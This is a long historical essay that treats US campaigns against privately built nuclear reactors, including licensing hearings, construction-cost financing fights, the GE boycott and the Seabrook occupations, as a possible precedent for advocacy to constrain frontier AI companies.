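# Anti-nuclear-power campaigns against private utilities as a precedent for AI advocacy

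## How private reactors were licensed and paid for

In the 1970s and 1980s, opponents of nuclear power in the United States campaigned against reactors that private electricity companies were building. They occupied construction sites, contested the plants in licensing hearings and tried to cut off the companies' funding. *Firm Behavior and the Evolution of Activism* (Piazza and Perretti, 2019) counted 341 anti-nuclear protests that the *New York Times* reported between 1960 and 1995. Companies eventually cancelled about half of the reactors they had proposed, though scholars disagree about how much the protests contributed.

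The movement against nuclear power may be a closer guide for people who want to slow or constrain artificial intelligence (AI) than the movement against nuclear weapons, which they often look to. Companies make most of the leading AI models, and the nuclear-power movement fought companies, whereas governments owned the weapons. Its two most relevant campaigns were at Seabrook, in New Hampshire, and Shoreham, on Long Island in New York. Protesters began occupying the Seabrook site in 1976, and the plant opened only in 1990, after its main owner had gone bankrupt. At Shoreham, the local utility finished a reactor, but it never entered commercial service because county and state officials refused to take part in evacuation planning.

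Neither story makes much sense without knowing how an American reactor got its permits and its money.

### Why companies built the reactors

Congress ended the federal monopoly on nuclear technology with the Atomic Energy Act of 1954. *A Short History of Nuclear Regulation, 1946–2009* (Walker and Wellock, 2010) traces the decision mostly to the Cold War. Forecasts showed no pressing need for nuclear electricity, but officials feared that the Soviet Union or Britain would develop it first.

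The Act left open who should build the plants. The Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), which had the job of both promoting and regulating the new industry, wanted private firms to do it. Democrats on the congressional committee that oversaw the AEC wanted a larger public role, and in 1956 two of them proposed a bill for the government to build six pilot plants. Congress narrowly rejected it.

Most builders of US reactors were investor-owned utilities, which are private electricity companies with shareholders. Each is usually a regional monopoly whose prices the state sets. A few public bodies, such as the federal Tennessee Valley Authority, also built reactors. Piazza and Perretti point out that in France and Russia, the government or state-owned companies financed nuclear power and a centralised system licensed it.

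To persuade reluctant American utilities to build reactors, the Atomic Energy Commission offered from 1955 to do reactor research in its own laboratories, pay for part of the industry's research, and lend utilities nuclear fuel without a usage charge for seven years. The utilities had to finance construction themselves.

Accidents were the other worry. According to Walker and Wellock, private insurers would cover at most $60 million per reactor, and a General Electric manager told Congress in 1957 that the company would stop work on a plant near Chicago unless the government added to that cover. Congress responded with the Price-Anderson Act, which provided $500 million of federal cover on top of the private insurance and capped the industry's liability at the total. Senator Clinton Anderson picked the $500 million figure rather arbitrarily, without basing it on an estimate of likely damage,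 to avoid giving the industry a blank cheque.

A version of the cap is still in force, but industry money has replaced the federal layer. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Backgrounder on Nuclear Insurance and Disaster Relief* (2025) puts the industry pool at more than $16 billion. Congress would have to approve any payment of damages above the limit, and the Congressional Research Service's *Price-Anderson Act* (2025) notes that the law doesn't specify where the money would come from.

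Anderson had been angry about the AEC's secrecy over a reactor near Detroit, and he amended the 1957 insurance bill to require a public hearing on every reactor application. The AEC disliked the amendments but accepted them to get the insurance. Opponents later fought the industry in these hearings.

The last inducement came from manufacturers, which sold 13 plants on "turnkey" terms between late 1962 and mid-1966. Under these terms, the manufacturer built the plant for a fixed price and took it through licensing. Montgomery and Quirk's *Cost Escalation in Nuclear Power* (1978) describes how these prices made nuclear power look competitive with coal. General Electric stopped offering turnkey contracts in June 1966, and from then on utilities increasingly ordered plants at their own risk, which meant they bore the cost of delays. They still ordered 31 reactors in 1967 and 38 in 1972. A utility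 has a duty to meet demand in its area, as Olson explains in a law review article, and forecasts at the time showed demand climbing steeply.

### The licence and the hearing

A reactor of this period needed two federal approvals. The utility first applied for a construction permit, submitting a safety analysis of the design and the site. Once construction had advanced enough to settle the final design, the utility applied for an operating licence, which allowed it to load fuel and start the reactor. The regulator timed this second review to end when the plant was complete. The AEC issued both approvals until 1975, when the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) took over its licensing work.

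The AEC used two steps because engineers could not yet settle every safety question on paper, and it did not want construction to wait until they could. At the first step it required only "reasonable assurance" that the plant would be safe, and it left the remaining questions for the second. In 1956 the AEC's expert advisers reported that they had too little information to vouch for the design of the reactor near Detroit at its planned site. The commissioners voted three to one to issue the permit anyway, and inserted the word "conditional". The Supreme Court upheld the two-step practice in 1961.

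Under this arrangement, the final decision came after the company had spent nearly all the money but before it had sold any electricity. The first step was also getting slower. Cohen (1979), in *Innovation and Atomic Energy*, calculated that utilities applying for a construction permit in 1966 waited 13 months on average, and those applying in 1970 waited nearly 38.

The public could take part in licensing through hearings. Before the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) could issue a construction permit, a board of one lawyer and two technical experts had to hold a hearing. For an operating licence, a hearing takes place only if someone with an affected interest requests it, according to the NRC's *Backgrounder on Nuclear Power Plant Licensing Process*. Under the heading *Hearings and judicial review*, the U.S. Code requires the commission to grant a hearing on request to any person whose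 interest the proceeding may affect, and to admit that person as a party.

Such a party is called an intervenor. *Nuclear Regulatory Commission Proceedings* (Hansell 1982), a guide for would-be intervenors, sets out the rules. People who lived, worked or owned land near the plant, sometimes as far as thirty or forty miles away, generally qualified. Customers who objected only to the effect on their bills did not. Each intervenor had to file "contentions" in advance, a list of the specific issues in dispute with the basis for each. Once admitted, an intervenor could present evidence, cross-examine witnesses and appeal. State and local governments could take part as an "interested agency" without filing contentions.

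These rights were formally broad but expensive to use. Cohen cites an estimate that a full intervention against a construction permit cost hundreds of thousands of dollars. Of the 92 permit cases in her sample that ended before 1977, a third had a major, well-funded intervenor and 18 per cent had no opponent at all. The boards also rejected many of the issues that intervenors raised. One North Carolina group filed 223 issues against a Duke Power plant, and the board accepted about a dozen. An intervenor could argue that a plant broke an NRC regulation, but not that the regulation was too weak. In another Duke Power case, the same group, without proper legal help, asked the board to take note of some journal articles on radiation. The board refused, and the group's evidence never entered the record.

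Hansell wrote that, as of 1982, the NRC had never refused a utility a licence for a nuclear plant, but he still thought intervention could be worth the money. NRC staff worked more carefully when they expected cross-examination, and the hearings drew press attention. At the Browns Ferry plant in Alabama, persistent intervenors showed that the design had one room for the control cables, not two as the utility had claimed. A fire that started in that room had crippled the plant for months. Hansell also pointed to the Bailly reactor in Indiana, whose owner won a construction permit over intervenors' objections but later cancelled the plant as demand weakened, costs rose and doubts about the site grew. Economists have disagreed over whether the statistics show that interventions themselves caused much delay.

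### Federal safety, state economics

A private reactor needed state approval as well as the NRC's. In *Pacific Gas & Electric v. State Energy Resources Conservation and Development Commission* (1983), the U.S. Supreme Court explained how federal and state powers had been divided since 1954. The federal government alone regulates radiation safety, while the states decide whether the region needs a new power plant, what type it should be, how the land may be used and what customers pay.

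The case concerned a California moratorium (a temporary legal halt) on new reactors until the federal government had approved a way to dispose of nuclear waste. Two utilities argued that the moratorium was really safety regulation. The Court accepted California's explanation that its purpose was economic, since a reactor with nowhere to send its waste might have to shut down, and upheld the moratorium. It added that a state could not halt construction because it thought reactors unsafe, so whether the moratorium was lawful depended on the reason for it.

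This division of authority meant that opponents had to make different arguments to federal and state regulators. They talked to the NRC about earthquakes, cooling systems and evacuation, and to the state's public utility commission about forecasts and bills. The commission sets a utility's prices and permitted profit and often approves its borrowing. The federal and state reviews overlapped somewhat, because a 1971 court ruling required federal regulators to review each plant's environmental effects, and that review came to include whether anyone needed the power. But dividing authority generally created more veto points, which are decisions by outside bodies that can stop or suspend a project.

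### Rate base, return and the cost of waiting

An ordinary company charges what the market will bear. A regulated utility charges what its commission allows, and the usual formula is:

*revenue = operating costs + depreciation + taxes + (permitted return × rate base)*

The rate base is the investment on which a utility may earn a return from its customers. With a rate base of $1 billion and a permitted return of 10 per cent, the utility may set prices to cover its costs plus $100 million a year for its investors. Traditionally a plant had to be "used and useful", meaning in service, before it could enter the rate base.

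That rule was tolerable when plants were cheap and quick to build. But a reactor took around ten years, during which the utility had to pay interest on borrowed money with no revenue from the plant. The money a utility has spent on a plant that is not yet running is called construction work in progress (CWIP). The long wait led to a fight over whether customers should pay a return on CWIP during construction or only once the plant produced electricity.

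If customers don't pay a plant's financing costs during construction, the utility calculates the cost of the capital tied up in the plant each year and adds it to the plant's cost on its books. Accountants call this amount the allowance for funds used during construction. *Regulatory and financial aspects of the utility industry rate treatment* explains that the allowance also counts as income, although the utility has received no cash. Customers repay it over the plant's working life, along with a return on the part still outstanding.

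An illustrative example, with invented round numbers, shows what delay does. A utility has spent $2 billion on a reactor and finances it at 12 per cent. Then the project stands idle for three years, with no further building:

*$2 billion × 1.12³ = $2.81 billion*

The same plant now costs $810 million more, assuming that the financing cost compounds. *Income quality of allowances for funds used during construction*, an article in a utility trade journal, reports that commissions generally did not let the allowance compound. Without compounding, the utility would record the plant at $2.72 billion, and the investors would be about $90 million short.

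Delay costs a company far more when a plant is finished than when it is only proposed. In the example, delay costs $20 million a month in the first idle year. The Congressional Budget Office's figure for a month's delay in getting a construction permit, which Cohen quotes, was $3.6 million. The two are not strictly comparable, because the official figure leaves out inflation, but most of the gap comes from how much the company has already spent.

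Who bears the cost depends on the CWIP rule. The table continues the example with compounding and a permitted return of 12 per cent, but without taxes or depreciation.

| | CWIP outside the rate base | CWIP inside the rate base |
| --- | --- | --- |
| During the three idle years | Customers pay nothing. Investors earn a return on paper only. | Customers pay $240 million a year, $720 million in all. |
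| When the plant opens | $2.81 billion enters the rate base. Customers pay a return of $337 million in the first year. | $2 billion enters the rate base. Customers pay a return of $240 million in the first year. |
| If the company abandons the plant | The commission decides how much of the $2.81 billion customers must repay. Investors lose the rest. | Customers have already paid $720 million. The commission decides who bears the $2 billion. |

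Customers pay less in total under the second rule, as supporters of CWIP often stressed. *Construction work in progress*, another trade-journal article, answers "generally yes" to the question of whether consumers benefit, because utilities' capital was so expensive. But the total is lower partly because customers pay earlier. Three yearly payments of $240 million, invested at 12 per cent, would grow to $810 million, the same amount that the first rule adds to the plant. Customers gain only if their money is worth less than 12 per cent a year to them and they are still customers when the plant opens.

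The objection about the risk of failure is harder to rebut. The North Carolina Center for Public Policy Research, in *CWIP shifting the investment risk*, objected that CWIP moved part of the investors' risk onto customers and might encourage utilities to build unneeded plants. In the example, if the reactor never runs, customers under the second rule have paid $720 million and get no electricity in return.

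Regulators were divided over whether to allow construction work in progress (CWIP) in the rate base. GAO's *Construction Work in Progress Issue Needs Improved Regulatory Response* (1980), a report by Congress's auditors, found that 33 state commissions allowed at least some by late 1979. The federal commission also did so for wholesale power, but its decisions covered only about 12 per cent of the country's power revenues, according to the Congressional Research Service (1984), so state decisions affected much more money. In one Houston case, the Texas Observer (1979) reported, CWIP accounted for 70 per cent of a $50 million rate increase.

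A utility that could not charge customers for CWIP had to cover a plant's costs until it opened with money from lenders and shareholders, who were wary at the time. In *Federal Energy Regulatory Commission Needs To Act on the Construction-Work-In-Progress Issue* (1981), GAO listed high inflation, high interest rates, rising construction costs and falling demand among the industry's troubles, and doubted that companies could attract the capital to finish what they had started. The Congressional Budget Office, again quoted by Cohen, named financing as the major cause of a fifth of construction delays at nuclear plants. CWIP was also the central issue in several referendums, and in 1979 New Hampshire outlawed the charge while Seabrook was still under construction.

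## The argument that reactor campaigns fit AI better than disarmament campaigns

People who fear the most capable AI systems often compare them with nuclear weapons, and many proposals for controlling AI borrow from arms control. OpenAI's founders, for example, have suggested an equivalent of the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear facilities around the world. Anyone who accepts the comparison will naturally look to the movements against the bomb for lessons in campaigning. The argument for looking at the reactor campaigns instead has four premises:

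1. Governments ordered, paid for and owned nuclear weapons, so disarmament campaigns had to work through elections, legislatures and treaties.
2. Companies ordered most American reactors, and those companies needed investors, customers and permits.
3. Companies build most frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models.
4. What a campaign can do depends on what its target needs from others.

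Nobody seems to have made this whole argument at length, though activists have drawn related lessons from earlier campaigns. Waging Nonviolence's *4 lessons for climate organizers from the anti nuclear movement* (2016) took the reactor campaigns as a model for climate groups. In Transformer's *Will AI safety become a mass movement?*, an organiser at PauseAI US, which wants a halt to frontier AI development, says climate campaigning taught him not to trust industry. AI governance scholars have discussed some of the premises separately, usually for other purposes.

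### The Nuclear Freeze

The Nuclear Freeze campaign of the 1980s illustrates what disarmament campaigners could and couldn't do. It called for a halt to the testing, production and deployment of nuclear weapons. Harrison (2023), in *Efficacy of AI activism*, credits it with petitions carrying several million signatures, successful referendums in nine states and a resolution in the House of Representatives. President Reagan at first suggested that the Soviets had manipulated the protesters, but later said "I'm with you". In 1983 he told his secretary of state that if arms control remained an issue, he might go to the Soviet leader and propose eliminating all nuclear weapons.

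But none of the nine states had the power to freeze nuclear weapons. Meyer, in *How to Save the World*, a study of citizen campaigns on nuclear weapons, points out that state and local officials have no say in weapons policy, and that judges and even members of Congress have indirect influence at most. The referendums could only make the arms race more awkward for the president. The movement declined once Reagan softened his rhetoric, although military spending was rising and NATO was placing new nuclear weapons in Europe. Meyer still thinks the movement achieved a good deal. In his account, it pushed the administration back to arms control, which gave the Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev room to continue the reforms that ended the Cold War.

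A state had much more direct authority over a reactor than over nuclear weapons. When New Hampshire banned charges for construction work in progress (CWIP) in 1979, the company building Seabrook could no longer collect them from its customers there.

### Private targets and private politics

*Private Politics* (Baron 2003) introduced the term "private politics" for conflicts that the parties pursue without relying on lawmaking or the courts, such as consumer boycotts. Public politics is the contest over what government will do, and the Freeze is an example.

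The reactor campaigns targeted private utilities, but they were mostly public rather than private politics. Intervenors argued before federal licensing boards, opponents of CWIP went to state commissions and to voters, and county and state officials kept Shoreham closed. The occupations at Seabrook are harder to classify, because the protesters obstructed the company directly while also trying to win over the public and its officials.

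Campaigners had leverage over private utilities because public bodies decided whether the utilities could run their plants and what they could charge. Private ownership alone did not give campaigners that leverage, so a private company that needed less from public bodies would be much harder to pressure with the same methods.

Some AI campaigners do practise private politics. The Midas Project, a nonprofit, set out to draw attention to companies that lag behind the industry on safety. *Corporate campaigns work*, an essay on an online forum, argues for more such groups, using animal welfare campaigns as its model. Animal advocates won about 3,000 new corporate policies in ten years. Of the companies that had promised to stop using eggs from caged hens by the end of the previous year, 88 per cent had done so.

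Those campaigns combined groups that threatened bad publicity with groups that gave companies friendly advice. Baron's (2012) analysis of this combination, *The Industrial Organization of Private Politics*, concludes that a greater threat from the confrontational activist makes companies compete harder to work with the cooperative one. But *Being mindful of the incentives created by pressure campaigns* warns that campaigners can easily reward a company for looking better when they meant to make it behave better.

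### What writers on AI take from nuclear history

*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw on nuclear history for lessons about AI. Hatz sorts them into four problem areas: the early governance of new technologies, international security, international institutions, and domestic safety regulation. Protest movements are not one of the four. Several of the works on domestic regulation discuss nuclear power, but they treat the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) as a possible model for an AI regulator, or the industry's liability rules as a model for AI accidents. They focus on how to regulate reactors well and barely discuss the people who tried to stop them.

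Hatz reports that scholars often contrast private industry's dominance in AI with early state control of nuclear technology. They usually raise this contrast as a reason not to copy nuclear institutions. It can also be a reason to compare AI advocacy with campaigns against private utilities' reactors rather than with disarmament campaigns.

Two articles reject the weapons comparison as a basis for AI policy. Klyman and Piliero (2024), in *AI and the A-bomb*, stress that AI development is spread across tens of firms and countries. In 2023, companies built 51 notable machine-learning models and governments built two. AI Frontiers' *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* (2025) gives three differences: AI has uses in almost every sector, it needs no ingredient as easy to control as enriched uranium, and its strategic value grows by degrees, whereas even one crude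 bomb transforms a country's position.

Neither article recommends reactors as the better comparison. Klyman and Piliero look to agreements on cyberattacks, outer space and biological weapons, and the AI Frontiers article prefers bodies such as the US Food and Drug Administration. Several of their objections would also count against the reactor precedent because a power reactor, unlike an AI model, has few uses, stays where it was built and can't be downloaded.

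Harrison comes closest to a method for choosing between precedents. He compares what drives each technology's development, including who develops it and its commercial and strategic value. He also compares why people want to restrain it, including whether they fear a catastrophe and whether a disaster has already shown the danger. He thinks electricity and the printing press are poor precedents for restraining AI because individual inventors developed them, whereas a handful of very rich companies are building frontier AI amid rivalry between the United States and China.

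Harrison's test gives a mixed result when applied to reactors and bombs. Reactors are closer to AI in who builds them, but weapons are closer in the rivalry between great powers and in the size of the catastrophe that people fear.

Harrison also estimated how much protest had mattered in each of his cases, measured as the probability of the outcome with the protests minus its probability without them. The table gives some of his estimates.

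| Outcome | Estimated effect of protest, in percentage points |
| --- | --- |
| Germany's phase-out of nuclear power, 2011–2023 | 10–30 |
| Reagan's move towards a nuclear freeze | 20–40 |
| The arms treaties that followed | 5–15 |
| Kazakhstan giving up its nuclear weapons | 5–15 |
| Sweden abandoning its nuclear weapons programme | 1–15 |
| Europe's de facto moratorium on genetically modified crops | 30–50 |
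| Cancellation of SCoPEx, a Harvard experiment in cooling the climate | 30–60 |

Harrison's estimates are rough guesses. He spent only two to five hours on each case, except for genetically modified crops, which he studied for 70 to 80 hours for *Go mobilize* (2023), and he says that he may have overlooked important factors. The estimates also don't support the idea that reactor campaigns worked better than disarmament campaigns. He gives no figure for the American reactor campaigns, and his only estimate for nuclear power, which concerns Germany, is lower than his estimate for the Freeze's effect on Reagan.

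One reader objected to the whole exercise in a comment on Harrison's post, arguing that campaigners could easily learn the wrong lessons from restrictions on nuclear power and genetically modified crops. The reader said politicians can placate a worried public without understanding the problem, but AI policy needs politicians who do understand it.

### The General Electric boycott

Governments owned the bomb but hired companies to make its parts, and at least one disarmament campaign targeted one of those companies. In June 1986 a group called INFACT, which had already run a six-year boycott of Nestlé over infant formula, launched a boycott of General Electric (GE). GE had won more than $6 billion in defence contracts the year before, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Boycott Launched to Halt GE Nuclear Arms Production*, and was the country's fourth-largest weapons contractor. It also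 sold refrigerators and light bulbs, so shoppers could take part. A group of GE shareholders who opposed nuclear power also backed the boycott.

Hospitals mattered more than shoppers because a single scanner could cost over $2 million. INFACT worked through doctors and religious organisations that owned hospitals. Diagnostic Imaging's *Oscar kicks up GE boycott effort* (1992) reported that the group listed 34 hospitals that had bought $43 million of equipment from GE's competitors. Two years earlier, it had listed five hospitals and $2.76 million in purchases.

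Later claims were larger. In Multinational Monitor's *GE Can Be Beat* (2001), INFACT's director, Kathryn Mulvey, put the documented losses in medical sales at $75 million or more. *Corporate accountability & the military-industrial complex* (Hartung 2024), written with INFACT's successor organisation, puts them at well over $100 million. All of these figures come from the campaign. A loss of $100 million would equal about 2 per cent of the $5.2 billion in revenue that Multinational Monitor's *General Electric* (1988) reports for GE's aerospace business in 1987 alone. But the boycott also took up executives' time and led GE to spend more on image advertising.

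In November 1992 GE agreed to sell its aerospace division, which made its nuclear weapons components, to the defence contractor Martin Marietta for $3.05 billion. INFACT declared victory and called off the boycott the following spring. GE denied that the boycott had any effect. Seattle Times' *Aerospace -- Ge Sells Aerospace Unit* (1992) placed the sale in the context of shrinking defence budgets, and the two companies spoke of doubling their resources and cutting overheads. Mulvey conceded that the end of the Cold War played a part, but added that analysts had expected GE to win a growing share of the shrinking market, so the company had a reason to stay. Her point has some force, but companies also commonly leave declining industries when they can get a good price. The boycott probably made the decision easier, but it is hard to say more than that.

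The weapons work continued under the new owner. Burch (1993), in *General Electric on parole*, celebrated the sale as a victory but noted that Martin Marietta had taken over building the components. One example is the Pinellas Plant in Florida, a government-owned factory that made neutron generators for nuclear weapons. EECAP's *Pinellas Plant* lists GE as the contractor from 1957 to 1992 and a successor company from 1992 to 1997. By the time of the *Pinellas Plant Annual Site Environmental Report for Calendar Year 1993* (1994), Martin Marietta was running the plant, which the government still owned.

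GE said it was only filling government orders, but the campaigner Mulvey argued that it lobbied to create them. Hartung writes that GE then had the largest lobbying operation of any nuclear weapons contractor, so its departure removed a powerful advocate for more weapons.

The boycott shows that disarmament campaigners had options besides elections and treaties. It also shows why pressure on a contractor achieved less than pressure on a utility might, because as long as the government wanted the bomb, it could hire another company to make the parts. The method would also be hard to use against other arms makers. Hartung accepts that companies such as Lockheed Martin may lack the weak points of a firm that sells to consumers, and suggests pressing their investors and university partners instead.

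### The government behind the utilities

The premise that reactors were a private business needs qualifying too, since the federal government promoted and subsidised them. According to the Boston Globe's *Legacy of Seabrook nuclear protest debated* (2017), political leaders vowed to build as many as 1,000 reactors by the end of the century. Robichaud writes in *Asterisk* that the Atoms for Peace programme shared civilian nuclear facilities with other countries to extend American influence.

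The federal government's enthusiasm for nuclear power also made its permit requirement less useful to opponents. A permit requirement gives campaigners little leverage over a company if the agency has never refused a permit.

The federal government wanted reactors, but it left utilities to raise most of the construction costs, and the states controlled what customers paid. *Nukes' Achilles Heel*, by the Clamshell Alliance, the group that organised the Seabrook occupations, identifies the industry's weak point as its dependence on the public to cover those costs. Disarmament campaigners had no similar weakness to target, because the government paid for nuclear weapons out of taxes. The premise therefore holds in a narrower form. The state created the nuclear power industry, but private companies were still vulnerable because they had to raise the money.

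### How private is frontier AI?

Klyman and Piliero counted 51 models from companies and two from governments, which supports the premise that companies build most AI, at least for 2023. Governments have since become bigger customers. In July 2025 the US Defense Department announced contracts worth up to $200 million each with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI.

These contracts make the developers a little more like GE, which told its critics that it was right to support the government. But the contracts are still small for companies of this kind. Harrison notes in *Go mobilize* that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had talked by 2023 of raising as much as $100 billion. By comparison, nuclear weapons brought in about 11 per cent of GE's revenue when INFACT targeted it, by Mulvey's figures.

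Closer ties between AI developers and government would weaken the reactor comparison. Defence money would make a developer less dependent on investors and ordinary customers, and a government that relied on a company's models for its security would have a reason to protect it from state or local opposition. If a government took over frontier development altogether, the comparison would fail, because campaigners would be in much the same position as the Freeze. Hatz notes that some people have proposed a government-led effort like the Manhattan Project.

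### What it costs a company to give in

The premise that a campaign's power depends on its target's needs is the most plausible of the four, but it leaves out how much the target stands to lose by giving in. A former campaigner at The Humane League, an animal-welfare group, made this point in a comment on *Corporate campaigns work*. In the commenter's experience, a simple rule explained most companies' decisions:

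*give in if the cost of withstanding the campaign ≥ the cost of meeting its demands*

A food company that switches to cage-free eggs pays a modest percentage more for one ingredient, and a medium-sized campaign can easily cost it more than that. But a company that expects AI to transform the economy may see no limit to what it could lose by falling behind. The commenter recalled that Google, which had more than 90 per cent of the search market, went into "code-red" when Microsoft added a chatbot to its rival search engine. Harrison similarly concludes in *Go mobilize* that campaigns aimed directly at AI firms are unlikely to stop development, because the firms respond less to short-term profit than biotechnology companies did.

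The commenter later became less sure. If falling slightly behind is so damaging, a campaign that causes even a small delay could seriously harm a company, and the threat of delay might win concessions. This is closer to what happened to the utilities. But delay hurt utilities through their financing costs, whereas it would hurt an AI company mainly because its competitors kept working, so the technology would keep advancing.

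### Stopping a company and stopping a technology

If a utility abandoned a reactor, no competitor was ready to finish it, and the local danger that opponents feared went away. An AI developer has competitors at home and abroad that can serve its customers, and any of them could cause the catastrophes that groups such as PauseAI fear. Klyman and Piliero add that many models just one generation behind the frontier are free to download. In this respect, an AI company under pressure looks more like GE, whose weapons work passed to Martin Marietta, than like the owner of Seabrook.

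AI also resembles the bomb in that one country's restraint offers limited protection if others continue development. Harrison expects AI regulation to need an international agreement in the longer term, although he thinks the United States could impose a temporary moratorium alone because of its control over computer hardware. The history of nuclear weapons is more useful on this problem than the history of reactors. Only nine countries have the bomb, and Robichaud attributes this mainly to other governments deciding that they were better off without it. Security guarantees, export controls, the threat of sanctions and a growing norm against acquiring nuclear weapons all helped.

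A defender of the reactor precedent can reply that an analogy may hold for tactics but not for goals. Campaigners could learn from Seabrook how to delay a company or worry its lenders, and still look to arms control for the kind of agreement they eventually want. Hatz's review gives this reply some support, since she found that writers on AI drew useful concepts and warnings from nuclear history even where the two technologies differed greatly.

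How well the reply works depends on the campaign's goal. A campaign can get one company to accept outside safety tests regardless of what developers in China do. But if it wants the whole world to stop building more capable systems, it cannot succeed one company at a time. It would have to use its influence over companies to push governments to negotiate with each other. The Freeze is the better guide to that, because stopping Shoreham required no treaty, while by Meyer's account the Freeze helped bring a reluctant president back to arms control.

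## Case history: the occupations at Seabrook

The protesters at Seabrook occupied a construction site to try to stop a company from building a nuclear plant there. They drew on two earlier protests, one by a lone man in Massachusetts and one by farmers in West Germany.

### Montague and Wyhl

On the night of 22 February 1974, Sam Lovejoy, a 27-year-old who lived on a communal farm, went to a 500-foot weather tower in Montague, Massachusetts. Northeast Utilities had built it to gather data for two proposed reactors. NEPM's *50 years ago, act of civil disobedience in western Mass. ignited a* (2024) recounts that he loosened the steel cables until the tower fell, then flagged down the first passing car, which was a police car. At the station he handed over a signed four-page statement. He faced up to five years in prison for destroying personal property. Lovejoy defended himself at the trial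 and called expert witnesses on radiation, but the judge acquitted him on a technicality, because the tower was real property rather than personal property.

Northeast Utilities postponed the Montague plant indefinitely in 1976 and cancelled it in 1980. Several people from Lovejoy's commune later helped organise the campaign at Seabrook.

The German protest began in February 1975, when about 300 people, mostly middle-aged farmers and winegrowers, walked onto a reactor site at Wyhl and stopped every machine within an hour. Thousands more joined them. *Ideology and the Clamshell Identity* (Downey 1986), which is based partly on attendance at the Seabrook group's meetings, reports that the occupation lasted more than a year and led to the plant's cancellation.

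The Wyhl occupation was harder to copy than it looked. The historian Stephen Milder notes in the Environment & Society Portal that people along the upper Rhine had spent four years building alliances and holding smaller protests before the occupation. The police also learned from Wyhl, and they were ready when activists tried to occupy two sites in northern Germany. Those attempts turned into pitched battles.

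### The Clamshell Alliance

Opponents of Seabrook tried official channels first. Local groups fought the project almost from the time the company proposed it in 1969, and residents testified before the licensing board. In early 1976 several coastal towns, including Seabrook, voted against the plant, but the state and the company went ahead. The board approved the construction permit that June. Clamshell Alliance's *Taking Direct Action*, a history by participants, presents the permit as the moment when some residents gave up on the regulators.

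Opponents of the Seabrook plant founded the Clamshell Alliance, a loose federation of New England groups, in July 1976. The alliance planned to occupy the site repeatedly, with ten times as many people each time. On 1 August, 18 New Hampshire residents walked down the railway tracks to the site, some carrying saplings to replant the marsh, and police arrested them all. Newspapers counted 179 arrests at a second occupation three weeks later. Members were delighted to learn that police had also declined to detain a minor, because that brought the total to 180, ten times the size of the first group.

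The Alliance set the next occupation for 30 April 1977 and spent months preparing. Everyone taking part had to attend a training session of five to seven hours, where they practised staying calm by playing both police and protesters. They then joined an "affinity group" of about eight to fifteen people, who camped together and looked after each other. According to Clamshell Alliance's *Seabrook*, each group had a medic, someone to handle the press, someone to watch for disrupters and a supporter who stayed off the site. A spokesperson took each group's views to a committee for the whole occupation.

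The groups decided by consensus instead of voting, revising a proposal until nobody blocked it. *The Theology of Consensus* (Kauffman, 2015) traces the method to the Quakers, who believe that patient discussion will reveal God's will. Two staff members of a Quaker organisation, the American Friends Service Committee, taught it to the Alliance but left out the theology.

The Alliance also told the police its plans in advance, though participants' accounts differ on how much it disclosed. In one account it shared everything, while in another it withheld the exact routes and the farms where people would camp. This openness suited the Alliance's hope of winning over the police, but it did not win over William Loeb, the editor of the state's largest newspaper, who compared the protesters to Nazi storm troopers.

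### The occupation of April 1977

Time's *The Siege of Seabrook* reported that about 2,000 people reached the site by road, across the salt marsh and in boats piloted by local lobstermen. The police let them in. Harvey Wasserman, who helped run the Alliance's media work, wrote in Common Dreams (2007) that Governor Meldrim Thomson had wanted to keep them out, but the state police worried about chaos on the nearby interstate highway and thought it would be easier to arrest people on the site.

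The protesters pitched tents, dug latrines and held meetings. Thomson arrived by helicopter the next day and told them they were trespassing. The police gave them about an hour to leave, then arrested 1,414 people.

The protesters had been released without paying bail after the earlier occupations and expected the same again. But Thomson demanded that people from other states pay. Most refused, and most of the New Hampshire protesters refused too, out of solidarity. The state held them in five National Guard armories and several county jails. In the armories they ran workshops on nuclear power and put on talent shows, one of them judged by a panel of guardsmen.

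State officials estimated that the standoff cost New Hampshire $50,000 a day, and the attorney general, David Souter, thought the total could reach $1 million. By 12 May the National Guard's bill alone had reached $290,566, according to an Associated Press report in the Michigan Daily, *Nuclear protesters freed on personal recognizance* (1977). Thomson appealed nationwide for donations and received $4,200. The expense put pressure on the state, but the company building the reactors did not have to pay for the armories.

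The detentions also kept the protest in the news when it might otherwise have ended after a weekend. The Harvard Crimson reported that week that some 800 journalists had obtained press passes for the occupation, but that much of the national press was absent when the arrests began. The detentions gave reporters nearly two weeks to cover more than a thousand prisoners who refused to pay for their release.

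On 13 May the state released the last 500 or so protesters without bail. This was closer to a compromise than to the "definitive victory over corporate power" that Wasserman calls it. Prosecutors wanted to avoid clogging the courts, and the protesters accepted guilty verdicts they could appeal. The first to appear in court received a $100 fine and 15 days in jail. One protester told the Associated Press, "We haven't stopped the Seabrook nuke. But we've definitely made our point."

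*Over 2,000 protesters occupy the Seabrook Nuclear Power Plant construction site* (HISTORY.com Editors, 2023) reports that the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) had halted construction before the occupation because of a dispute over the cooling system. The Environmental Protection Agency feared that warm water from the plant would harm marine life.

The occupation had more effect on other activists. Downey counts about three dozen similar groups that formed over the next year, including the Abalone Alliance, which fought the Diablo Canyon plant in California. But some Clamshell members later concluded that the protest had succeeded only because officials made the mistakes of letting people onto the site and then setting high bail, neither of which New Hampshire repeated.

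### The legal rally of 1978

The Alliance planned to bring 18,000 people to Seabrook on 24 June 1978. By then the company had built tall fences, so occupying the site would probably mean cutting them. Some members thought this was acceptable because a fence mattered less than the lives the reactor endangered. Others considered property destruction a form of violence, or feared it would lose them public support. Both sides quoted the Alliance's founding statement, which called for direct, nonviolent action that would "put life before property".

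Thomas Rath, who had succeeded Souter as attorney general, made use of the dispute a few weeks before the occupation by offering the Alliance a legal rally beside the plant if everyone agreed to leave afterwards. Cindy Leerer, who sat on the Alliance's Coordinating Committee, writes in Clamshell Alliance's *The Grapes of Rath* that he knew from police spying how divided the group was and how slowly it made decisions.

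The committee at first insisted on conditions, including an immediate end to construction. But local support was collapsing. All but one of the landowners who had offered staging grounds withdrew, fearing violence. *Beyond Seabrook* (Schneider 1978) reports that company employees had harassed residents and that state helicopters had buzzed them. The committee then accepted Rath's offer without fully consulting the local groups. By Downey's account, a decision by the whole Alliance took at least two months.

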